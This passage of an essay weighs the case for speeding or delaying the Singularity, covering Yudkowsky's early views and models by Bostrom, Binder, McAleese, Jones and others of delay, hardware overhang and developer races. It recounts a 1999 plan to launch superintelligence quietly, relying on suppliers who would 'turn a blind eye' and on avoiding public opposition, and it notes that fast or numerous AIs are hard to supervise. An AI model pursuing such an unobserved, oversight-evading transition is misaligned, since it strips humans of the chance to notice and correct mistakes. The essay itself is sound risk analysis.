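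The premise also assumes that only the Singularity would prevent those deaths. Medical researchers might learn to slow ageing with less powerful tools, and each year of life they added would make waiting less harmful. People can also reduce the danger of war in other ways. Yudkowsky's own plan included research on self-sustaining space stations, in case nanotechnology came first. A partial remedy would weaken the case for speed but not eliminate it, since some people who could have been saved would still die. Bostrom calculated in 2003 how small such losses are, on the impersonal view, compared with extinction.

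Cures also have to reach people to save them. They might arrive late if even a superintelligence had to run trials and build factories, as Max More expected, or they might go only to the people who controlled it. Delay alone barely weakens the argument for an earlier Singularity. If cures follow the Singularity by ten years, bringing the Singularity forward by five years still brings the cures forward by five. That saves roughly as many people, though not the same ones, and Yudkowsky's grandparents might not be among them. Exclusion is a more serious problem, because if only half of humanity gets the cures but a catastrophe would kill everyone, the other half takes the risk without getting the benefit.

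Yudkowsky dismissed this worry in 2000. He thought the forces involved would be so much greater than any differences between people that they would affect everyone alike, "like a tidal wave washing across a pond". That might be true of a superintelligence that chose its own values, but it is much less likely if its makers chose them, because they could tell it to serve them.

If the makers' choices matter, it also matters who gets there first, and hurrying may change who that is. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to lead to a worldwide war, but he still argued against bans that would slow its development, because he thought rogue states or terrorists would then develop it instead. If slowing down can change who builds a technology, speeding up can too. It might favour careful developers or whoever is most willing to skip the tests.

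Hurrying can also make the arrival more abrupt. The 1999 plan depended on supercomputer suppliers who would "turn a blind eye" when it was time to run the final program, and on politicians who wouldn't interfere. Its author hoped for a transition so quick and quiet that the public would have no time to oppose it. Such a transition would be very close to the hard takeoff Vinge feared, and few people would be in a position to notice a mistake.

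Some ways of hurrying are safer than others. Vinge's projects to amplify human intelligence might bring the Singularity forward and also help people keep up with it. An early start might also be gentler if it came before a large stock of unused computing power had built up. So the argument for hurrying need not assume that speed has no side effects, but only when the method's side effects are harmless or good. In that form, it supports particular projects rather than going as fast as possible in general.

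### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky had several chances to reconsider before he changed his mind. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he dates the first to 1997 or 1998, when he heard other enthusiasts say that nanotechnology would be easy to defend against. He pointed out that attackers had held the advantage since 1945, and realised that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. Until then he had thought that technology could kill individuals but not destroy the whole future. He decided that people had to develop AI at full speed to have it before nanotechnology, which gave him a new reason to do what he had already been planning.

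By September 1998 he was less confident that he would survive, but his plan had not changed. He wrote in a post that month that his dedication to the Singularity would be much the same whether the probabilities in question were 0% or 90%. He saw this as a strength because it let him consider the arguments calmly. But if a plan to hurry doesn't depend on the chance of disaster, evidence about safety can't correct it.

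Around 2000 Yudkowsky began to study how to build morality into an AI, at first as a fallback in case there turned out to be no true morality for it to discover. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* treats benevolence as something designers have to produce through the structure of an AI's goals. This view undermined his case for haste, but he was slow to see it. When he revised the *Principles* in April 2001, he admitted that Friendly AI had made things "a bit more complicated", but he left in the advice to create the Singularity as fast as possible. The Singularity Institute, which he had helped set up in 2000, planned to start programming as soon as it had the money. As late as 2002, he wasn't sure that his original plan would have failed.

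He finally gave up the belief that a superintelligence would be good without anyone making it so. That belief had supported the first two premises. Without it, the chance of a good outcome depended on work that nobody had yet done. The institute's purpose changed as well. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

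After the change in his views, Yudkowsky still thought that waiting does harm. In his later essay *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he says that when he considers the bad luck people are born with, he thinks first of death and old age. He also still believed that bans and slow regulation do serious harm. *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008) cites an estimate that the US Food and Drug Administration's long approval process prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful medicines and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones. The public hears about people harmed by a bad drug but mostly doesn't notice those who die waiting for a good one.

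One reader of the post objected that the estimate leaves out useless or dangerous remedies that nobody tries to sell because they would never be approved. Another doubted that figures about medicine generalize well to other technology, since an unsafe steam engine in the 1800s might kill a few dozen people at worst. The second objection matters more here. A regulator can withdraw a bad drug after approving it, and most people will never have taken it. Nobody could withdraw a superintelligence that had killed everyone, so although the drug figures show that delay can be deadly, they can't establish that haste is safer. Yudkowsky came to weigh these dangers very differently than he had at 17, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book calling for a worldwide halt to superintelligence development.

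## Calculations of delay against extinction risk, 2003 to 2024

Yudkowsky recommended comparing plans by multiplying the probability of each future by its value, but he never did the calculation. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) did it for technological delay in general. He argued that, on the impersonal view, safety matters far more than speed, although his opening figures seem to support moving as fast as possible.

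### The cost of delay in future lives

Bostrom pointed out that an advanced civilisation could use the energy of stars to support worthwhile lives. In every year before such a civilisation spreads through space, that energy goes unused and those lives don't happen. He estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. Machines around a single star might perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second or fewer. The supercluster could therefore run 10<sup>13</sup> × 10<sup>42</sup> ÷ 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>38</sup> simulated minds at once. If each mind lives for about a century, a century of delay means 10<sup>38</sup> fewer lives, or roughly 10<sup>29</sup> fewer for every second.

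People who doubt that a simulation could be a person can use Bostrom's more cautious figure. He supposed that the average star could support ten billion biological humans, or 10<sup>23</sup> in total, so that each second of delay would still lose over ten trillion lives. He did not rely on a much higher published estimate, 10<sup>46</sup> lives a century, because it assumed that people could use all the wasted resources productively.

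On these figures alone, bringing technology forward by one second would do more good than almost any other charitable act, but they leave out the possibility that people never settle the supercluster. If the settled future lasted a billion years, or ten million centuries, it would contain 10<sup>45</sup> lives at 10<sup>38</sup> lives a century. Raising the probability of reaching it by one percentage point would add 10<sup>43</sup> expected lives, the number lost through 100,000 centuries of delay. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom wrote "over 10 million years" because galaxies last for billions of years.

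The number of lives per century cancels out of this calculation, so the answer is still ten million years with biological humans, or with only a thousand people around each star. The answer depends on how long the future would last. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worth accepting if it lowers existential risk by more than one chance in a billion.

An EA Forum encyclopedia entry, also called *Astronomical waste*, makes a similar argument, drawing on Paul Christiano. The universe is about ten billion years old, so its resources probably don't decay by much more than one part in ten billion each year. A decade of delay would then lose about a billionth of the attainable value. A 0.1% existential risk during the same decade would lose a thousandth of it in expectation, a million times as much.

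### Why people alive today have more reason to hurry

The result changes on the person-affecting view. Bostrom explained that almost any large action changes who will be conceived, so it usually leaves no particular future person better or worse off. The interests at stake are therefore mostly those of people already alive. He supposed that extinction would cut about 40 years from each of their lives, or 240 billion years in total for the six billion people alive in 2003. He thought this a very large disaster, but roughly as large as world poverty, hunger and disease.

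That comparison assumes that nobody now alive will see the settled future. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to give them less than about a 1% chance of seeing it, because a Singularity or a cure for ageing might come within their lifetimes and technological forecasts are often wrong. He was less sure how much they would gain. Extra money does little for someone who is already rich, but advanced technology might turn resources into greater mental powers and billions of years of experience, whose value may not diminish in the same way. If it doesn't, even a 1% chance is worth an enormous amount.

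On the person-affecting view, it matters a great deal who is alive when the technology arrives. Someone who dies of old age a year earlier gets none of the benefit, whereas on the impersonal view other people can enjoy the future in their place. Bostrom concluded that person-affecting utilitarians should emphasise speed and weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, but he didn't calculate the best balance between them.

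### What the ten million years depend on

Bostrom's exchange rate holds only if future lives count as much as present ones. Economists often discount the future, giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one year of delay reduces the value of the whole future by about 1%, so cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth about one year of delay instead of ten million. McAleese guessed that a year of alignment research would achieve roughly that reduction, which makes the choice between delaying and not delaying a close one.

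In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord rejects this kind of discounting. He cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to when others receive a benefit, even if they are impatient about their own, and he thinks there are strong moral reasons to treat people equally whenever they live. He accepts that money is worth less later if people will be richer, but this calculation counts lives and wellbeing, not money.

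Bostrom's figure also depends on a long future being likely once people have survived the immediate danger. The EA Forum post *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward* describes an objection by the philosopher David Thorstad. If existential risk stays high, people who escape one catastrophe will probably meet another soon. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 more years. Reducing the immediate risk by one percentage point is then worth ten years, a million times less than Bostrom's figure. Improvements in the quality of life raise the value of survival, but they have little time to build up if the risk remains high. Survival has astronomical value only if the present is a temporary "time of perils" and later centuries are much safer.

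This objection is weaker against delaying the Singularity than against some other ways to reduce risk. If an aligned superintelligence could prevent nearly all later catastrophes, a successful Singularity would itself end the time of perils. McAleese assumes that it could, but this assumption needs defending, because an AI that is itself safe may still leave people with rival governments and new weapons.

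Others doubt that the risk is large enough to dominate the decision. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether to speed up science in general, finds that the answer depends mainly on extinction risk. It favours superforecasters' low estimates of that risk and treats faster science and lower technological risk as separate goals. A low estimate doesn't rule out delay on Bostrom's view, since a one-in-a-billion reduction in extinction risk is enough to outweigh a year of delay. But it does weaken the case for delay on any view that discounts the future or expects it to be short.

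Ord raised a different problem in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He imagined a burst of work that puts every kind of progress, including technology, institutions and morals, permanently one year ahead. If life is getting better, people reach each improvement a year sooner. Whether humanity gains overall depends on what happens at the end of human history.

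Suppose that humanity will end on a fixed date, perhaps because of an asteroid. Moving progress forward by one year then replaces a year at today's quality of life with a year at the final, higher quality. In Ord's notation, moving progress forward by a time δ*t* is worth about (*v*<sub>τ</sub> − *v*<sub>0</sub>)δ*t*, where *v*<sub>0</sub> is the value of a year now and *v*<sub>τ</sub> is the value of a year at the end. If a year is worth 1 today and 10 at the end, moving progress forward by one year is worth 9.

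If humanity's end comes from its own progress, for instance from a weapon that people are bound to invent and use, being a year ahead brings that end forward by a year too. People still skip one year at today's quality, but they get no more good years in exchange, so the value is −*v*<sub>0</sub>δ*t*, a loss of 1.

In Bostrom's 2003 calculation, this loss doesn't occur because people fill the supercluster sooner but the stars still burn out on the same date. Ord doesn't say which kind of end is more likely. He allows that an advance might skip some danger as well as time, which could make it worthwhile even if the end also moves. His comparison with existential risk agrees with Bostrom's. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, advancing by a year while the end date stays fixed is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of surviving the near future. Ord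 thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve.

A faster Singularity need not resemble Ord's uniform advance, however. People may speed up AI without also speeding up laws, institutions and alignment research. That would change the order of developments, and the effect on the chance of survival could be far larger than the value of a year in either of his cases.

### A rule for choosing the date

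The ten-million-year figure includes only the value of the lost time. A delay also exposes people to background risk. If that risk is 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay would add about one percentage point of risk, cancelling the one-point reduction it was meant to achieve. In 2021 Damon Binder published a model that weighs the two dangers directly.

In Binder's model, people can build a superintelligence whenever they choose. If it is aligned, humanity achieves its full potential, and if not, humanity goes extinct. The only aim is to make the good outcome as likely as possible, so the date matters only if it changes that likelihood. Ignoring the date's other effects is reasonable on the impersonal view if the future is as long as Bostrom supposed.

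Let *h* be the background risk per year and *q* the transition risk at the time of launch. The chance of surviving until year *t* is e<sup>−*ht*</sup>, so the overall chance of success is:

*P* = e<sup>−*ht*</sup>(1 − *q*)

Now consider waiting slightly longer. If transition risk falls at a rate *r*, the wait adds *rq* per year to the chance that the launch succeeds. But people might die out before they get to launch, which costs *h*(1 − *q*) per year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as *rq* is greater than *h*(1 − *q*). The best moment is when the two are equal:

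*rq* = *h*(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = *h*/(*h* + *r*)

Suppose that background risk is 0.1% a year and that transition risk starts at 50% and falls by a fifth each year, which is a continuous rate of *r* = −ln 0.8 = 0.223. The best time to launch is when transition risk reaches 0.001/0.224, or about 0.45%, which takes ln(0.5/0.00446)/0.223, or about 21 years. The overall chance of success is then 97.5%, compared with 50% for an immediate launch.

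Launching too early lowers the chance of success more than launching too late. The chance is 93.7% for a launch after ten years and 97.0% for one after thirty. So someone who is unsure of the best date, but fairly confident of these rates, should lean towards a later launch.

The answer changes with the background risk in these calculations, which use the same formula and keep the 50% starting risk and the 20% annual fall.

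| Background risk per year | Transition risk at launch | Wait | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 31 years | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.45% | 21 years | 97.5% |
| 1% | 4.3% | 11 years | 85.7% |
| 10% | 31% | 2 years | 55.7% |

Each tenfold increase in background risk shortens the wait by roughly ten years. Even at 1% a year, far above most estimates of existential risk, people should wait about a decade. The starting risk does not affect the level of risk at which people should launch, only how long they take to reach it. Raising the starting risk from 50% to 90% lengthens the wait at 0.1% background risk by only three years, from 21 to 24.

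Slower safety progress lengthens the best wait, but only up to a point. If transition risk falls by 10% a year instead of 20%, the best wait grows from 21 years to 38, and people should accept about twice as much risk when they launch. If it falls by 2% a year, they should wait 117 years. With a 50% starting risk, waiting stops being worthwhile when *r* is no greater than *h*. People should then launch at once, despite an even chance of dying, because the background danger would reduce their chance of survival faster than research increased it.

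Binder also concluded more generally that if background risk never falls below some fixed level, people should eventually launch, however dangerous the system is, because waiting forever means certain extinction. Even if research removes the transition risk completely, the chance of survival after waiting *t* years can't be better than e<sup>−*ht*</sup>, where *h* is the annual background risk. So with a 50% starting transition risk and a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting more than 693 years can't beat launching immediately.

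A government might use a different *h* from humanity's, because it can be destroyed in a war that most people survive. If it faces a 1% chance of destruction each year, it will want to launch at a transition risk of 4.3%, almost ten times the level that is best for humanity. Binder inferred that publishing a safety technique could increase existential risk, by making a launch safe enough for such a government but not for everyone else. That could happen if the government would otherwise have held back, but if the risk was about to fall below its threshold anyway, the technique would mainly change the launch date.

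The rule also relies on transition risk falling steadily. That risk could instead rise during the wait, for example because of a hardware overhang, and the calculation would then need a different risk curve.

### McAleese's comparison with other dangers

McAleese compared the same two quantities in 2022, using published estimates of background risk. The rule is to delay superintelligence if a year of alignment research would reduce the risk from AI by more than the year's delay would increase other risks. McAleese put the reduction from research at one percentage point a year.

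To estimate the background risk during a delay, McAleese used Ord's estimates of existential risk over a century. These were about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and for all natural dangers together. They add up to about 0.003% a year, roughly 300 times less than the benefit of research. McAleese wrote that, on these numbers alone, people could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without accumulating much background risk.

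New technologies are a greater worry. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen dangers of human activity and 1 in 50 from other dangers of human activity. Together these come to about 8%, close to the 10% he gave AI. An aligned superintelligence might help people survive these dangers if it came first. Otherwise, people would have to survive them without its help and then face the danger from AI as well. McAleese therefore said that speeding up AI might reduce total risk if the danger from other technologies was rising or higher than the danger from AI.

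But the choice of date depends on how much risk each year of delay adds and removes, not on the two totals. Spread evenly over a century, the 8% risk from other dangers is about 0.08 percentage points a year, roughly a twelfth of the percentage point that alignment research is assumed to remove. An earlier date would be safer only if the other dangers were concentrated in the next few years, or if alignment research achieved much less than McAleese supposed.

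The best launch date also changes more abruptly with background risk under McAleese's linear estimate than under Binder's curve. If research removes one percentage point each year from a 50% starting risk, then under Binder's method the best choice is to wait the full fifty years if background risk is below 1% a year, and to launch at once if it is above 2%. The date changes gradually only between those values. In Binder's example, the absolute gains from research shrink as the risk falls, so waiting stops being worthwhile long before the risk reaches zero. McAleese drew a straight line, guessing that the factors that speed up research and those that slow it down would roughly balance.

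An earlier calculation had suggested the opposite. *Differential technological development* describes a simple model based on a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. Its results suggested that speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce people's total exposure to the most extreme dangers, because they would spend less time exposed to the other dangers. This is compatible with McAleese's rule, because the comparison depends heavily on the estimates that go into it.

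McAleese preferred to avoid the choice by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. If people could delay engineered pathogens along with AI, they would gain time for alignment research without spending that time in greater danger. McAleese acknowledged that the necessary cooperation might be hard to achieve.

### Growth as a way out of danger

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster technological progress usually makes long-term survival more likely. In its basic model, the danger at any moment depends on the level of technology. People pass through these levels in order, and some are more dangerous than others.

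Suppose people must pass through a stage with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. If it lasts 100 years, the total risk is about 9.5%. If they move through it twice as fast, the total is about 4.9%. Faster progress may increase the danger at first by bringing people to the risky stage sooner, but they would have reached it anyway. Stopping in that stage is the worst choice, because even with a small yearly risk, catastrophe eventually becomes nearly certain. If no safer stage follows, catastrophe is inevitable at any speed.

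Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect a safer stage. As people become richer, extra consumption adds less to their wellbeing and the future they could lose becomes more valuable, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. Existential risk may therefore rise with technology at first and then fall, even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", which resembles a pattern economists have proposed for pollution.

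They illustrated the effect with a simulation that starts in 1949 and puts today's existential risk at 0.1% a year. In it, the risk rises for about another 25 years before policy brings it down, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. If the jump left people with even one year less of the alignment research that McAleese describes, they would lose more safety than they gained.

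The result also requires safety measures to speed up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which they don't. Danger is proportional to the level of technology, but safety measures reduce it by a factor of (1 + *t*)² as calendar time *t* passes. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the total danger is finite and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving for ever. If people accelerate technology so that it grows as (1 + *t*)<sup>1.5</sup>, the total becomes infinite and the chance falls to zero. Preparation for the Singularity could also depend on calendar time, if it needs years of research, debate and institution-building that faster AI doesn't provide.

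The authors separately consider danger that comes from introducing a technology rather than living with it, which is closer to the Singularity as a one-off event. If each new technology carries a fixed risk when people try it, acceleration makes people take the risks sooner but doesn't change the total. Acceleration raises the total if trying several technologies at once is more dangerous than trying them one by one, and lowers it if trying them together is safer. Good policy can make acceleration safer in this case too, because one precaution may cover several experiments, though the authors warn that some precautions, such as safety equipment, must be repeated in each laboratory.

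The paper considers a general acceleration under sensible policy. It states that its results are not a case against regulating risky technologies, and that a severe enough failure of policy could reverse them. It therefore gives a good reason not to halt growth in general, but much less reason to bring forward AI in particular.

### How much extinction risk growth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of AI, rather than which date would be best. In his simplest model, people can run an advanced AI for as long as they like. Each year of use raises consumption by about 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. If they survive until they stop, they keep the level of consumption they have reached.

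How long to run the AI depends on the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption. Jones used American figures of about $250,000 and $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. In his example, with 10% growth and a 1% yearly extinction risk, people should keep running the AI until the ratio reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the risk. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

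How fast the ratio rises depends on γ, economists' measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. The ratio then rises from 6 to 10 only after consumption has grown about 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% risk of extinction. When γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, so people should stop running the AI after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the AI carries a 2% yearly risk instead of 1%, they shouldn't run it at all, even when γ is 1.

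Jones then considered a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. In an extreme version, the good outcome is infinite consumption immediately. He also considered cases where AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

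| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because it can't raise wellbeing above the ceiling. Longer life makes far more difference. A person who escapes death from disease gains years of life, which are also what extinction would take away, so the ceiling doesn't limit the benefit. This supports the early advocates of speed on one point, that their case depends much more on ending ageing and disease than on ending poverty.

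Without any health benefits from AI, giving more weight to the future makes people more cautious, as in Bostrom's argument. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, reducing the discount rate lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same reduction raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every future generation would live longer and, in this version, the population would grow faster forever. Jones checked the idea in a simpler case with a fixed number of births, where a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to double everyone's lifespan.

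These figures can be reconciled with Bostrom's conclusion that people who care about the far future should put safety first, because Jones considers a different alternative. In Jones's single gamble, people who turn AI down never get its benefits, so all later generations live shorter lives. Bostrom was comparing an earlier arrival with a later one. If people can wait twenty years and then use a safer AI, later generations still get their long lives, and only the people who die in the meantime lose out. Accepting a 91% risk might therefore be better than never having AI but far worse than waiting.

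Jones acknowledged that he had left out this option, and that it might be best to delay until further work could no longer reduce the risk. He also treated a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths should accept less risk than his table allows.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculated that the value usually placed on a life implies paying about $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than annual output per person. In most of the cases he modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI was justified, even when he gave no weight to future generations.

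### Where the models disagree

The models differ most in how delay affects transition risk. For Binder and McAleese, the risk falls as people spend more time on safety. For Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safety comes mainly from technology and wealth, so slowing everything down also prolongs the danger. In Jones's gamble, the risk is fixed, and people can only take it or refuse it.

Whether waiting lowers extinction risk can depend on what makes the transition risk fall, even if the other numbers stay the same. Suppose the transition risk is 50% and the background risk is 0.1% a year. If the transition risk falls by 20% for each year of waiting, total risk is lowest after a wait of about 21 years. If it falls only when technology as a whole advances, a general slowdown means people face the same 50% risk later, after more years of background risk. Waiting lowers total risk again if people can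 slow AI alone while other safety work continues.

Moral views also change the answer, but here they affect how long to wait more than whether to wait. Adding ordinary deaths, at 0.75% a year, to the background risk gives a crude version of the person-affecting view, which Bostrom (2026) models much more fully. If transition risk still falls by 20% a year, this addition shortens the best wait from 21 years to about 12 and raises the acceptable risk from 0.45% to 3.7%.

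The rate of safety progress is therefore the number people most need to know, but none of these models measures it. Binder chose a rate to illustrate the method, and McAleese's rate of one percentage point a year is equivalent to a guess that alignment would take about fifty years to solve.

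## Whether waiting makes the Singularity more dangerous

The calculations that favour waiting assume that transition risk falls over time. Between 2010 and 2014, several researchers, mostly at Oxford and the Singularity Institute, described ways it could rise instead. Computers could become so powerful during the wait that the eventual breakthrough would be abrupt. More rivals could join the race to build a superintelligence, or another dangerous technology could arrive first.

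### Hardware overhang

Forecasters have often based their dates for human-level AI on the growth of computing power. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) sets out the usual argument: hardware more powerful than a human brain will be cheap within a few decades, programmers will probably write the software within twenty years of that, and so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

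Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, explained why the second step is doubtful. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had improved far less. He suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that researchers have to run one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for a year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten years.

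How abrupt the Singularity is depends on whether hardware or software comes last. If hardware comes last, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford. They won't be able to run many copies of it, and further progress will be only about as fast as they can get more machines. If software comes last, there will already be far more computing power than the AI needs, which is called a hardware overhang. Its makers could run many copies at once, or a faster or larger version, and an intelligence explosion could follow almost immediately. Sandberg concluded that an early Singularity would start gradually and a late one would be very sharp. He found it hard to make a coherent case for one that was late but smooth.

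The size of the overhang depends on how fast computing power grows and how long the software is delayed. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a two-year delay multiplies it by about 6, a five-year delay by 2.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 98, and a ten-year delay by about 9,500. After a five-year delay, a laboratory that could have run 1,000 AI researchers could run 98,000. If the software could use the extra power for speed, as Salamon (2011) expected, the laboratory could instead run the same 1,000 up to 98 times as fast, so that each could do a year's work in under four days.

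Shulman and Armstrong, in an outline of a paper on AI arms races, explained that this would be dangerous because people can't supervise in detail AIs that think much faster than they do or exist in enormous numbers. Sandberg added that most societies would be unprepared for a sudden breakthrough after years of disappointment, and would have little time left to make the AIs docile.

The calculation assumes that people delay the software but keep improving the hardware. If they also limited chip production so that computing power grew by only 20% a year, a five-year delay would multiply computing power by 2.5 instead of 98. McAleese suggested slowing hardware progress for this reason, but expected chip makers to resist. It would be easier for cloud companies to refuse large amounts of computing power to customers who aren't committed to safety. Sandberg had also considered slowing hardware,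 and asked who would want to. Halting AI development might itself slow hardware progress somewhat, since fewer people would buy AI chips, though existing chips would remain.

The size of the overhang also depends on which software work stops. Suppose that governments ban large training runs, but researchers keep finding more efficient algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. With hardware growing 2.5-fold a year, people could do 15 times as much with their machines after one year and 225 times as much after two. The real figure would probably be lower, because the ban would stop some of the large experiments that researchers need to find and test better algorithms. Halting training runs, algorithm research and chip production together would create almost no overhang.

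Extra computing power may also improve AI less than the 98-fold increase suggests. An EA Forum *Summary* of David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* reports his objection that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. If each doubling adds the same amount to performance, a 98-fold increase adds between six and seven times that amount. This is a good reply to the fear that an AI built later would be vastly more intelligent from the start, but a weaker one to the fear that there would be 98 times as many AIs, since a large workforce can be hard to control even if no member is exceptionally intelligent.

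### What the figures for 2025 and 2026 imply

Computing power is growing at about the rate used in the calculation. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The capacity to run AI agents, which is a better measure of how many copies people could run, has grown faster. Epoch AI estimates in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* that it grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, a nearly hundredfold overhang would build up in three years instead of five, though Epoch AI expects the growth to slow.

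It is harder to tell whether hardware or software now limits AI progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, fewer than outsiders had typically estimated. This suggests that software has been the main limit and that developers could scale up a breakthrough quickly. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If researchers need it to discover better algorithms, the 2010 argument was wrong to treat hardware and software as separate limits. Slowing hardware growth would then delay software too, and shrink any overhang the slowdown might otherwise create.

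The figures also weaken Sandberg's claim that an early Singularity would be gentle. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that had just trained the first AGI could run many copies on the same machines. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how AIs that took over AI research might improve their software very quickly without new chips. If they did ten times as much research in a given time as people do now, the sixfold gain in efficiency that now takes a year could take about five weeks. Erdil's doubt about fixed computing power applies here, because the experiments might not speed up along with the thinking. So going ahead now wouldn't avoid an overhang, though waiting can enlarge it.

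### Races between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the kind of arms race Vinge feared and shows when competition makes developers careless.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

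Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x*/µ, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*. But it also adds *x* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when:

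*se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

More competitors make each team less cautious, because a team that will probably lose has less to fear from its own carelessness. When µ is 2 and enmity is full, two teams choose complete safety, while five choose a safety level of 0.4 and face a 60% chance of disaster. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 2 and teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's.

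| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's | Only their own | Everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowing about capabilities increases the danger because teams can then judge when taking risks would help them win. A team that learns it is weak can win only by cutting corners on safety. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but the smaller its lead, the less careful it can be while staying ahead. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, so at full enmity a lead of 0.5 means a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 means a 90% chance.

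More teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and µ is high, since the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took more risks. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Armstrong and colleagues still thought that encouraging teams to merge would usually be the most helpful way to change their number. Newer work supports the general worry about having more teams. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that fragmentation shifts an industry's fixed pool of resources towards speed.

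The 2013 model also doesn't let rivals respond to each other's choices. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In equilibrium, both race at full speed if the danger is low and show restraint if it is high. At intermediate levels, either can be an equilibrium.

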